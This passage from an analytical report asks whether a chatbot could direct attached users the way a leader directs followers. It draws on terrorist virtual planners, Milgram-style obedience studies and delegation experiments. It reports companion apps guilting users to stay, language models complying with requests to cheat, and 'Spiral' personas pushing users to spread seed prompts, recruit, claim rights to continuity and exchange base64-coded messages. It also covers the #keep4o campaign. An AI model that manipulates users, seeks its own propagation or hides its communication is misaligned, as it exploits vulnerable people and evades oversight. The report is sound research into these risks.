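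Other planners provided contacts and a little money. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani arranged for $700 to reach Mohamed Jalloh, a sympathiser in Virginia, through a relative of Jalloh's in Sierra Leone. Mohamed Hassan, an American in Somalia, passed on a religious interpretation of a dream to Elton Simpson, who later attacked an exhibition in Texas. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens plausibly read this as encouragement to attack, but the surviving messages are cryptic. But one man in Minnesota refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack.

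The planners' greatest weakness was that they could not tell who they were dealing with. Al-Sudani put Jalloh in touch with a supposed supporter who turned out to be an FBI informant. He also encouraged Emanuel Lutchman, a New York man, to plan an attack with three accomplices, who all worked for the FBI. In five of seven American cases from 2015 and 2016, the sympathiser was dealing with both a planner and an informant or undercover agent.

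Sympathisers had the same difficulty checking who was writing to them. Zammit had tentatively included a 2016 Australian plot in his count because the perpetrator seemed to have taken instructions from abroad. He removed it when a court revealed that both of the man's overseas contacts were undercover police officers.

Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, analysed 57 virtually directed plots from 2014 to 2020 and found that 89% failed, so about six succeeded. Most of the successful plots used simple methods. He suggested that online messages could be intercepted and that the people carrying out the plots lacked experience.

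Dass also discussed the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, which killed more than 130 people. One attacker said in an interrogation video that an online preacher had recruited him with a promise of payment. This is weak evidence, because he was a prisoner speaking to his interrogators. The attackers apparently also had links to a network in southern Russia that stored weapons, so the deadliest attack attributed to remote guidance may have depended on local organisation as well.

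### Whether guidance made attackers more effective

In *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017) called the planners a critical terrorist innovation. But in *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, Cragin and Weil (2018) concluded that virtually planned attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by foreign fighters, people who had travelled to join the group. In-person training and contacts apparently gave the foreign fighters an advantage that messages could not.

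That comparison does not show whether remote guidance is better than no guidance. Among Islamic State plots in Western Europe, those in closer contact with the organisation seem to have had more complicated plans and succeeded less often. Guidance may have made plotters too ambitious, or the messages may have exposed them.

The most detailed figures concern where people became extremists rather than who guided them. *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Hamid and Ariza, 2022) covers 439 people involved in 245 completed or thwarted jihadist attacks in eight Western countries between 2014 and 2020. It classifies them by whether they were radicalised mostly through in-person contacts or mostly through online ones. The table shows the share of people in each category who completed an attack.

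| Main setting of radicalisation | Acted alone | Acted in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 60% | 19% |
| Online | 18% | 5% |

People with offline connections succeeded more often than those without, whether they acted alone or in a group. But with or without those connections, people who acted alone were more than three times as likely to complete an attack as those in groups. Each additional plotter might talk or attract police attention.

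When groups did succeed, they could do more damage. Those who had radicalised offline were 15% more lethal in groups than alone. In completed attacks, people in the offline category killed 370 people, while those in the online category killed seven. A few very large attacks account for many of these deaths, so the totals are a poor guide to a typical plot. Still, the pattern suggests that organisation raises both the harm a plot can do and the chance that the police will stop it.

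These figures are only indirect evidence about guidance. The online category includes both people mentored by a recruiter and people who only talked to others with similar views. Someone who became an extremist among friends could also have taken instructions by message later. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, a study of 231 people, found that terrorists tended to operate both online and offline, so a strict division between the two can mislead. It also found reason to believe that using the internet made terrorists less likely to succeed.

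### What the missing plots do to the comparison

Researchers can count only the plots they know about. A lone sympathiser who considers an attack and then loses interest may leave no trace, but one who discusses it with a planner leaves messages. Databases also set a threshold for what counts as a plot. Cragin (2025), in *Foreign Terrorist Fighters*, covers 780 Islamic State operations outside the group's conflict zones and counts a disrupted plot only if it became public and the perpetrators had chosen a target, bought weapons and made plans.

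An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 people plot with guidance and 100 without, and that ten in each group succeed, so guidance makes no difference. The police find the guided plotters' messages, so 80 of their 90 failures become public, but only 30 of the 90 unguided failures do. A researcher would see ten successes among 90 guided plotters, or 11%, and ten among 40 unguided plotters, or 25%. Guidance would seem to reduce the chance of success only because fewer of the unguided failures became public.

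Hamid and Ariza's data may contain an extreme case of this. They identified eight people who had radicalised through online propaganda with no known contact with other extremists, and all eight completed their attacks, though they killed nobody. Isolation is unlikely to guarantee success. The researchers put people in this category only when the authorities had publicly described them that way, and people who fail alone may never be described publicly in those terms.

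Hidden guidance can distort the comparison in the other direction, because researchers who classify guided attacks as unguided will underestimate what planners achieved. Investigators first attributed at least two French plots to unguided individuals, then linked them to Rachid Kassim, an Islamic State planner. On the day of the Texas attack, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages, which the FBI could not read, with a terrorist overseas, probably Hussain.

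Informants in undercover operations can also make planners look busier than they were, as well as less successful. Lutchman's plot counts as a failure of remote guidance, but without the three accomplices the FBI supplied, he might never have got far enough for it to be counted.

The choice of cases also introduces bias. Aum is famous because its inner circle killed people, which most religious groups with close-knit leaders don't do. Its history shows what an inner circle makes possible, but not how often one leads to crime.

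### Which functions worked at a distance

The table compares how each case handled the seven functions of an operational layer.

| Function | Aum Shinrikyo | QAnon | Virtual planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the wish | Senior disciples heard it from the leader | Volunteers guessed from public posts | Planners explained what the cause required |
| Planning | Leader and senior disciples | Individuals, or outsiders who organised events | Planner and sympathiser together |
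| Recruiting and assigning | Leader and lieutenants chose members | Nobody with authority | Planners found and introduced people but could not vet them |
| Money and equipment | The organisation | Mostly the individual | Mostly the individual, with occasional small sums |
| Keeping secrets | Members kept quiet, until many testified | Usually no shared plan to conceal | Encryption, often defeated by informants |
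| Reporting results | Face-to-face contact | No private channel to Q | Messages and videos |
| Shielding the leader | The group denied his role until 2000 | Q's anonymity | Little need, since the group wanted credit |

QAnon had plenty of people to interpret Q's messages, but it mainly lacked people who could assign tasks, provide resources and report back. Q needed no lieutenant to take the blame because nobody knew for certain who Q was. Anonymity can give a leader deniability without an inner circle, but it also makes it hard to reward a follower or correct a mistake.

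Planners could do the work that was mostly talk from Raqqa, such as suggesting a target, approving a plan, giving religious reassurance or introducing one sympathiser to another. They could also offer rewards, as when al-Sudani promised to vouch for Lutchman to the Islamic State if he later reached Libya. They were much worse at judging whether a recruit was competent or an accomplice was genuine, and they could do little about equipment. An inner circle that lives with its followers has an advantage here, though it can still choose badly, as Sheela did with her surveillance team.

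The Islamic State is the closest human precedent for one source guiding many separated people, but its planners were not independent advisers. Dass described an external operations unit with regional commands, which assigned planners by the languages and regions they knew. Its head was responsible for approving operations. Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens thought it unclear whether the planners in their cases took direction from senior figures or acted independently. Either way, the planners benefited from the organisation's reputation, and sympathisers sought them out partly because they lived in its territory. This gave them more authority than an unaffiliated stranger sending the same messages from elsewhere would have had.

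The planners also wrote to people who had already adopted the Islamic State's cause. They could redirect someone like Abdulkader, who wanted to fight in Syria, but that does not show that they could have persuaded an ordinary lonely person to commit violence. The report's other question, whether someone attached to a chatbot would act on its behalf, therefore needs separate evidence.

Finally, remote guidance depended on a few people. Virtually planned plots fell sharply after 2016. By then, American and allied forces had killed several of the main planners, and the Islamic State was losing territory. Because the killings and the loss of territory happened at around the same time, it is unclear which contributed more to the decline. A chatbot could hold far more conversations than Hussain, but it might have just as much trouble telling whether the person replying was a believer, a fantasist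 or a police officer.

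## Experiments on delegation, following a leader and requests from AI

Court records show what Sheela's and Kember's subordinates did, but not how much they acted out of devotion rather than pressure or ambition. Researchers can partly separate these motives by changing one thing at a time and assigning people to conditions at random, but they have to use small stakes and, usually, people who have only just met.

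### Why people carry out a leader's aims

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a memory study. Each volunteer had to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock for every mistake, from 15 volts up to 450. The shocks were fake and the learner was working for Milgram. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) reports that in the best-known version everyone went to at least 300 volts, and 65% went to 450. Milgram thought that people who take instructions from an authority give up their sense of responsibility, a condition he called the agentic state.

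Milgram ran about 30 versions of his obedience experiment, and the share of volunteers who gave the maximum shock ranged from none to nearly all. Across all the versions combined, most volunteers stopped early. A simple tendency to obey authority doesn't explain why similar instructions got such different results.

Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, proposed that volunteers gave shocks when they identified with the experimenter and his scientific mission, and refused when they identified with the learner. They call this engaged followership, in which people actively work for a cause they share with a leader and think worthwhile. The paper's title echoes Kershaw's phrase.

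Repeating Milgram's experiments would have been unethical, so researchers tested indirectly whether volunteers' obedience was related to whom they identified with. They gave descriptions of 15 versions of the experiments to 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year psychology students, who judged how far each version would lead a volunteer to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* reported that identification with the experimenter strongly predicted more obedience, and identification with the learner strongly predicted less.

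The students had not yet learned about Milgram's studies, so they were probably not just recalling his results, as the academics could have been. But nobody had measured what Milgram's volunteers felt, and 15 versions are few data points. The versions also differed in ways unrelated to shared causes. Haslam, Reicher and Birney say in *Questioning authority* that identification with the experimenter was relatively low when he was out of the laboratory or when the learner was in the same room. An absent experimenter also can't pressure volunteers as easily, and a learner in the same room is harder to ignore, so the ratings would have predicted obedience in those versions even if pressure alone had determined it.

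### Orders and appeals to a cause

When a volunteer hesitated, Milgram's experimenter went through four set replies, or prods, starting with a polite request and ending with an order. In a later replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, 64% of participants continued after the first prod, 46% after the second, 10% after the third and nobody after the fourth. Only people who had already resisted three times heard the order, so this does not prove that orders backfire.

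In *Nothing by mere authority* (2014), Haslam, Reicher and Birney removed this problem by giving each participant only one of the prods. They recruited 100 people, all White British and mostly women, for an online task presented as neuroscience. Participants looked at 30 photographs of groups and had to pick one of five insulting words for each. This was easy at first, when the photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan, and unpleasant by the end, when it showed a family out walking. After each photograph, participants saw their prod and two buttons, one to continue and one to stop.

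| Prod | Average photograph reached | Finished all 30 | Answered the follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please continue" | 21.7 | 24% | 68% |
| "The experiment requires that you continue" | 26.9 | 64% | 88% |
| "It is absolutely essential that you continue" | 23.0 | 56% | 64% |
| "You have no other choice, you must continue" | 19.5 | 44% | 52% |

The appeal to the experiment worked best on every measure, but the results don't support the researchers' broader conclusion that people do not naturally obey orders. With 25 people per group, 64% and 44% are 16 people and 11, and that difference was not statistically significant. More people also finished after the order than after the polite request. The order, "You have no other choice", appeared above a button marked "Click to Stop", which contradicted it. It might work better coming from somebody with real power over the listener, such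 as the power to evict them.

The experiment also cannot show whether participants wanted to advance neuroscience or just wanted to be told why they should go on. Before it began, 25 other people had classified the prods, and the prods they most often saw as references to science were the same prods they most often saw as justifications.

Other studies are consistent with this. In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged five versions of Milgram's experiment with 14 actors, and nearly all refused to go on once the experimenter told them they had no choice. PsyPost (2022) described experiments by Megan Birney and colleagues in which people followed instructions further when they thought the work would advance a "hard" science such as neuroscience rather than social science. The same few researchers did most of this work, so independent replications would add more than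 another study from them.

Participants in the photograph experiment who answered the follow-up questions reported little identification with the researchers (3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) but strong identification with psychological science (5.4). They seem to have been working for a cause, whereas the disciples in Weber's account of charisma are devoted to a person. Haslam and his colleagues reply that a leader matters as a representative of the group, whether or not followers like him. At Rajneeshpuram the person and the cause were hard to separate, because disciples thought the commune could not exist without Rajneesh. Someone attached to a companion AI may feel affection for it without serving any cause, unless keeping the companion becomes the cause.

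### The case for pressure

*Obedience without orders* argues that Milgram did find obedience, because an authority can get people to obey without giving a direct order. On this view, it isn't surprising that the fourth prod ("you have no other choice") fails, because an authority who has to say that has already lost most of his influence.

Research in Milgram's archive gives this view some support. The experimenter departed from his script to reassure people who were wavering. The writer Gina Perry has argued that Milgram did not report several ways he steered volunteers to obey, or versions of the experiment in which they disobeyed. Unreported pressure would make the volunteers look more willing than they were.

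The volunteers' explanations fit neither theory well. In interviews soon after the experiment, many said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and relatively few mentioned a commitment to science. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) presents this as evidence against engaged followership. Haslam and Reicher answered that it is compatible with their theory, partly because of how people talk in such interviews. In *Multiple compliant processes* (2018), Hollander and Turowetz replied that several processes led people to comply.

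Their view seems the most plausible. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, say that their results refute the agentic state. But refuting the agentic state rules out only Milgram's version of the pressure theory, since someone can feel fully responsible for an act and still be afraid to refuse. Sheela's meetings about Turner likewise combined a cause, the commune's survival, with pressure on anyone who objected.

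### Why leaders use intermediaries

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular business to others. Economists have since tested two advantages of delegating such work. An intermediary may do what the principal would be ashamed to do, and may also take the blame.

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly had money to share with a recipient. Some principals decided the amount themselves, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who would give the least.

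This can happen without anyone asking for it. Suppose a principal has $10 and would feel mean if she kept it all. She can hire one of three agents to decide how much to give away. The first would give $4, the second $2 and the third nothing. She picks the third because his clients seem satisfied, so she never has to decide to give nothing herself. The agent can tell himself that he is only doing what she hired him for. If the other two notice who gets the work, they have a reason to give less next time.

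In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), subjects could choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice to somebody else. Other participants could then punish, which showed whom they held responsible. Delegating shifted the blame, and the chance to shift it was a strong motive to delegate. A simple measure of each person's responsibility predicted punishment better than theories in which people punish because they dislike inequality or want to repay unkindness.

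People knew that the principals in this experiment had delegated, as they must for blame to shift to a delegate. The principals therefore had no deniability in this report's sense, but delegating still helped them. A leader may likewise gain something from using lieutenants even if everyone later learns about it. The experiment does not show how much he would gain when the act is murder. Asahara's disciples released the gas, and the Tokyo court still did not treat him leniently.

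These experiments involved no disciples or charismatic leaders. A lieutenant who behaves worse than the leader would have may be doing what hired agents often do, so such behaviour is weak evidence of unusual devotion.

### Delegating a lie to a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, examined what happens when the intermediary is a machine. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, and a person or a machine then reported the results. Each point reported earned the participant one cent. Honest reports paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

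The first experiment had 597 American participants in four groups. In one group, participants reported the die rolls themselves. Another group wrote rules for what a machine should report for each number on the die. A third trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, one honest, one sometimes inflated and one always six. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

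About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, about 50% of those who chose examples, and about 15% of those who set the dial. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example "when the die shows 2, report 6". Someone using the dial asks for profit and leaves the method to the machine, as in an open-ended order. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating morally easier, because people can benefit without telling the machine, or admitting to themselves, exactly what it should do.

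This explanation is probably right, but it doesn't fully account for the results. Honesty also dropped among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. A rule leaves nothing vague, so merely having something else do the reporting must matter too. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the moral discomfort is only inferred from what people did. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, but 85% surely overstates how many people set out to cheat.

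Participants also did not seek out deniability. About half delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when they could use examples or the dial.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They could be as vague as they liked, but by their own description only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, which is close to the figure for written rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Being free to give a vague order apparently did not, by itself, lead people to ask for more cheating. The dial offered participants a profitable goal that they only had to accept, and a lieutenant who says "leave it to me" makes a similar offer.

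### Which agents refused

Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned more if they followed them. The people and the models differed most when the instruction called for maximum cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, whereas many people reported honestly and gave up the extra money. Swapping the instructions, so that people received those written for machines and vice versa, made no real difference.

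The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants had to declare earnings and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Machine compliance with requests for full cheating fell to about 60%. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks. In the tax task, unlike the first, principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines, which they wanted to declare 83% of income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

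The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on false reports, placed at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective, except with GPT-4, the oldest model.

These rates are weak evidence about current AI, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the dial controlled a simple program that raised numbers until they reached a target. The findings about people should stay valid for longer. Human subordinates sometimes refuse even when refusing costs them money, and a leader then has to persuade or replace them, as Sheela did when she fetched her tape recorder. A leader using a machine that nearly always complies would rarely have to do either.

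*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to machines made people behave better in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In the die task, by contrast, participants gained only by cheating, so what a task rewards may matter as much as who carries it out.

### When the AI makes the request

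A companion AI can also make requests of its user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined a very small one, that a user who has said goodbye stay a little longer.

They first tested six companion apps, sending each one 200 farewells, each after a short chat. GPT-4o, not real customers, wrote the user's side of the chats. Two researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rates for these apps ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker designed for wellbeing, had no manipulative replies, which brings the average for all six down to 31%.

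They then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie that ran on GPT-4. Participants sent a farewell and received one of six randomly assigned replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but did not tell participants beforehand.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages, on average | Further seconds, on average |
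|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that Jessie had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Jessie grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that Jessie existed only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly goodbye did. The hint made them curious, and several of the other replies made them angry enough to write back, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of these participants were polite, but one told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

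Of the replies, the plea most resembles a leader's appeal to loyalty, and it had the smallest effect. Guilt did not explain any of the results. The researchers had partly expected this, since people seldom feel guilty towards someone they met 15 minutes earlier. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The plea raised the average rating from 46 to 70 out of 100, while the hint left it about the same.

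An attached user might react differently. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) cite reports that some Replika users felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. They suggest that companions may make users feel protective, but they present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a longer acquaintance matters by having 1,160 people chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The length of the chat made no difference. But the chats differed by only ten minutes, and they used only the hint, which should depend least on a relationship.

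Staying in a chat is also very different from doing something for the chatbot. A person who signs a petition, donates money or runs an errand has to act after the conversation ends, perhaps under their own name, and has time to reconsider. Researchers could test this more directly by recruiting people who already have AI companions and randomly assigning them to receive the same request from either their own companion or an unfamiliar chatbot. They would then count how many people in each group carried it out. If more people acted for their own companion, the relationship would be the likely reason, since the request would be identical.

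### Brief tasks and years of devotion

Short experiments are good at showing that a change in circumstances alters what people do. The dial made people less honest than the rules did, and differences in character are very unlikely to explain this because Köbis and colleagues assigned participants at random. Similar mechanisms could well operate in a commune, alongside others that a laboratory lacks.

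These experiments are bad at detecting rare people, and a companion AI's influence in the world might depend on very few users. Suppose one user in 1,000 would do something serious if a companion asked. A service with a million users would have about 1,000 such people, but a group of 200 participants, about the size of those in the farewell experiment, would have an 82% chance of containing none (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Even the whole sample of 1,161 would have a 31% chance of containing none. If nobody in a group of 200 agreed to a request, the result would rule out only rates above about 1.5%, with the usual 95% confidence.

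Participants who refuse in an experiment also lose only a few cents or have an awkward moment with a stranger, whereas Avalos and her friends stood to lose the community they lived in. No ethics committee would let a researcher create that situation, so experiments cannot measure how often people in it would refuse.

Years of attachment might strengthen whatever effect 15 minutes can produce, if each favour makes the next one easier to grant. But experience can also make people less responsive. A user who has heard the same plea every night for two years may have stopped noticing it, and Sheela, who had seen more of Rajneesh than almost anyone, eventually decided that she was not willing to go to prison for him. Followers who have doubts also tend to leave, so those who remain after ten years may be more devoted than the original group even if nobody's devotion has grown.

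## What attached users have done on behalf of chatbots

A short experiment would miss rare users, but some of them posted publicly in 2025 and 2026 about what they did for chatbots. On Reddit, people posted on behalf of characters they believed they had awakened in ChatGPT. On X and elsewhere, users campaigned to stop OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, from withdrawing its GPT-4o model. Most of the awakened characters also seem to have begun on GPT-4o.

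### Spiral personas

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, to find out what people were doing under the influence of chatbots that had supposedly driven them to psychosis. She didn't use AI, in case it sabotaged the results, and the research and writing took her almost a month. Most of the people she found did not seem psychotic. They were posting for chatbot characters that she called Spiral personas, because their text kept returning to spirals, recursion and machine consciousness.

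The typical case began in April 2025, when a user reported that ChatGPT had "awakened" and now had a name. A few weeks later, the user introduced the persona on several forums with a long statement the chatbot had generated. The user posted less and less about earlier interests, and most new posts were the chatbot's text, signed by both. By the summer, some users had stopped writing anything themselves and were pasting replies back and forth so that two chatbots could converse. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

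By September 2025 Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit. She guessed there were between 2,000 and 10,000 in all, but said she was not at all confident. In another reply she put the upper end at tens of thousands. She had covered only about half the forums on one list and knew of similar groups on X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn. With around 800 million people using ChatGPT, 10,000 cases would be about one user in 80,000.

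Many of these users went on to start a project for the persona. Lopez first called this "a very consistent development", but in March 2026, in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, she put it at about 30% of cases. The article does not give the number of accounts behind that figure. Lopez found these users through their public posts on behalf of chatbots. Her sample therefore excludes people who talked to a similar persona regularly but told nobody, so the share among all such users is probably lower.

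She described several kinds of project, and users often combined them:

- Seeds are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half of her attempts worked.
- Spores are files that describe one particular persona, so that its user can restore it or move it to another company's model.
- Evangelism meant starting a forum, a Discord server or a website, or publishing a manifesto. An explicit aim of many manifestos was to get into the data on which companies train future models.
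- Advocacy meant arguing for AI rights. One "AI Bill of Rights" on Reddit included rights to existence, refusal, and memory and continuity.

One person can do all of this at a keyboard, with no accomplice and very little money, but it takes a lot of effort. Lopez thought most of these users were not the sort of people who would otherwise have taken on such a project.

### The coded exchange

In one Reddit conversation between two personas, the text switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that anybody can reverse with a free tool. Lopez presumed that the two users pasting the messages no longer knew what was in them. She thought the models had encoded the text themselves, without a program, because it was corrupted in places and the spelling had got much worse.

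The excerpts CivAI published begin with ground rules that prohibit killing and list protecting "memory" next to protecting children. A later message sets a publicity schedule of three short X posts and one Reddit comment a day, plus two Medium articles a week. It names four roles under "Recruitment": Glyph Seeder, Anchor Tester, Continuity Scribe and Field De-escalator. Each recruit would receive a one-page introduction and a first task of pasting an "anchor" into several AI systems and reporting what happened. Lopez believes an anchor is a seed prompt.

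This is a sketch of an operational layer, and a chatbot apparently wrote it. The table compares it and the other material Lopez collected with the seven functions.

| Function | What the chatbots' text contained | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the wish | Complaints of an "ache" at losing memory between chats | Took this as a wish to continue, and saved or moved personas |
| Planning | A posting schedule, and protocols for a new civilisation | Published the documents |
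| Recruiting and assigning | Four roles and a first task | Spread seeds and opened forums that few people joined |
| Money and equipment | Nothing in the published excerpts | Used their own accounts, subscriptions and websites |
| Keeping secrets | Base64 and strings of symbols | Pasted the coded messages in public, where Lopez decoded them |
| Reporting results | An instruction to report on the first task | Pasted other chatbots' replies back into their own chats |
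| Shielding the leader | Nothing; the ground rules asked for records that people could audit | Signed posts with the persona's name |

Lopez does not report anyone taking up one of the four roles. Users on these forums were already testing seeds on different models and posting the results, so the first task may only have described what they were doing.

The forums were a poor place to recruit. According to Lopez, a typical one had about ten subscribers, only its creator posted there, and hardly anybody voted. Users seldom posted about anyone else's persona. Lopez thought the chatbots' text showed more interest in community than the users did. Each user was devoted to a different character and had no obvious reason to take instructions from another user's character.

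### Whose idea the projects were

Readers of Lopez's essay raised several objections, and she answered many of them in the comments.

Some readers questioned the evidence. Lopez worked alone from public posts and had found few transcripts of the private conversations behind them. One reader wanted an anonymised table of accounts and dates, and others wanted interviews. She agreed that interviews and more rigorous research would help, and admitted she was not very organised about recording cases. When a reader challenged her claim that most cases were clearly harmful, she conceded that she might have overstated it and edited the essay. Her frankness is a reason to trust her account of what she saw, though it doesn't make her estimates more reliable.

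Pollak (2026), who has worked on AI-associated delusions, wrote that far more people had something like a revelatory or spiritual experience than became deluded. This gives a little independent support to Lopez's view that psychosis is only part of what is happening, but it does not show that chatbots get people to work for them.

Another objection, from the commenter nostalgebraist, was that the users might be altruists. These personas, he pointed out, present themselves as conscious beings in distress, and anyone who believed that and thought posting strange text would help might well post it. He compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as odd text that spreads from person to person, without mentioning what Christians believe.

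Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity explained much of the behaviour, but thought users also had an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. She added that the users' motives were irrelevant to whether the personas behaved like parasites, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling. Who supplied the belief and the plan matters more here than whether the parasite metaphor fits. People with altruistic motives can also do a lieutenant's work. Avalos, too, thought she was protecting something precious when she went looking for Turner's house.

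Some users may have been playing along. Lopez found the documents about replacing civilisation silly and wondered whether they were a kind of live role-playing, but she thought most users took the spiral ideas at least somewhat seriously and found them energising. Posts alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, because a believer and a dedicated role-player may post the same thing for months. The difference would show if the persona's text called for something expensive or dangerous, but none of the projects she describes was either.

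The most important objection is that the chatbot amplifies what the user brings to it. One commenter called the model a convex mirror that enlarges a person's half-formed ideas. Lopez doubted that spirals were a common idea about AI. She also noted that people with very different interests had apparently arrived at the same themes independently, and that some were upset to find "their" insights on a stranger's page. This is a good argument that the themes came partly from the model, but a weaker one that the projects did. By her own account, the few personas that opposed spiral ideas also seemed to be mirroring their users.

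Two cases from the same discussion suggest different origins for users' projects. One commenter described about three months in an exalted state, from April to late June 2025, while passing transcripts between several models. This person had told the chatbot to condense its personality into a short text because full transcripts took up too much space, so the idea of making something like a spore came from the user. In the other case, Lopez had a transcript of about 100,000 words that started with a seed prompt. She judged that the chatbot's replies then manipulated the user quite aggressively, until he began a project that seemed to involve spreading seeds. This is the best evidence she offers that a chatbot's text led to a project, but she acknowledged that saved instructions or earlier chats, which the transcript would not show, might have influenced the replies.

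The posts could also be misleading even if they were all sincere. Several commenters noted that text that encourages copying will spread whether or not anybody intended it to, like a chain letter. Suppose 1,000 users each receive a mystical message from a chatbot, and ten of the messages include a request to repost them. Five of those ten users comply. About ten of the other 990 users, or one in 100, post theirs anyway. Of the roughly 15 resulting posts, a third would include the request, although only 1% of the original messages did. Lopez's sample has this problem because she could find only what people had posted.

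A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, noted that talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive and asked what the idea would predict. It might predict, for example, that the activity would fall if the main host model disappeared. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But OpenAI restored the model to subscribers within days, and a craze might have faded by then anyway.

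### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions, testimonials and complaints. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back.

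Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and classified every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% said the user depended on it, for example for work, and 6% did both. Nearly 59% fitted none of the researchers' ten categories. Some users had named the model, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

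The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. Many posts were aimed directly at OpenAI. Of 598 replies, 231 were to Altman and another 60 to the company.

Lai also asked what turned private grief into a protest. Of the 31 posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. The 51.6% figure is rough because it comes from so few posts. Lai warned that people perform for an audience on social media, and that nine days of English posts on one platform may not represent everyone who lost the model.

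Attachment was only part of the reason that OpenAI gave in. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI said that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners objected that most of the users counted had free accounts and could not choose it.

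The second campaign was better organised. When Altman gave a live podcast interview on 6 February, one of the hosts said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, the movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded continued access, an apology, and the release of the model's weights, the numbers that would let other people run it. It said subscribers would cancel together on 13 February if OpenAI refused. One volunteer had collected more than 1,070 testimonials, and two others had surveyed 604 users. The campaigners also appealed to the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee.

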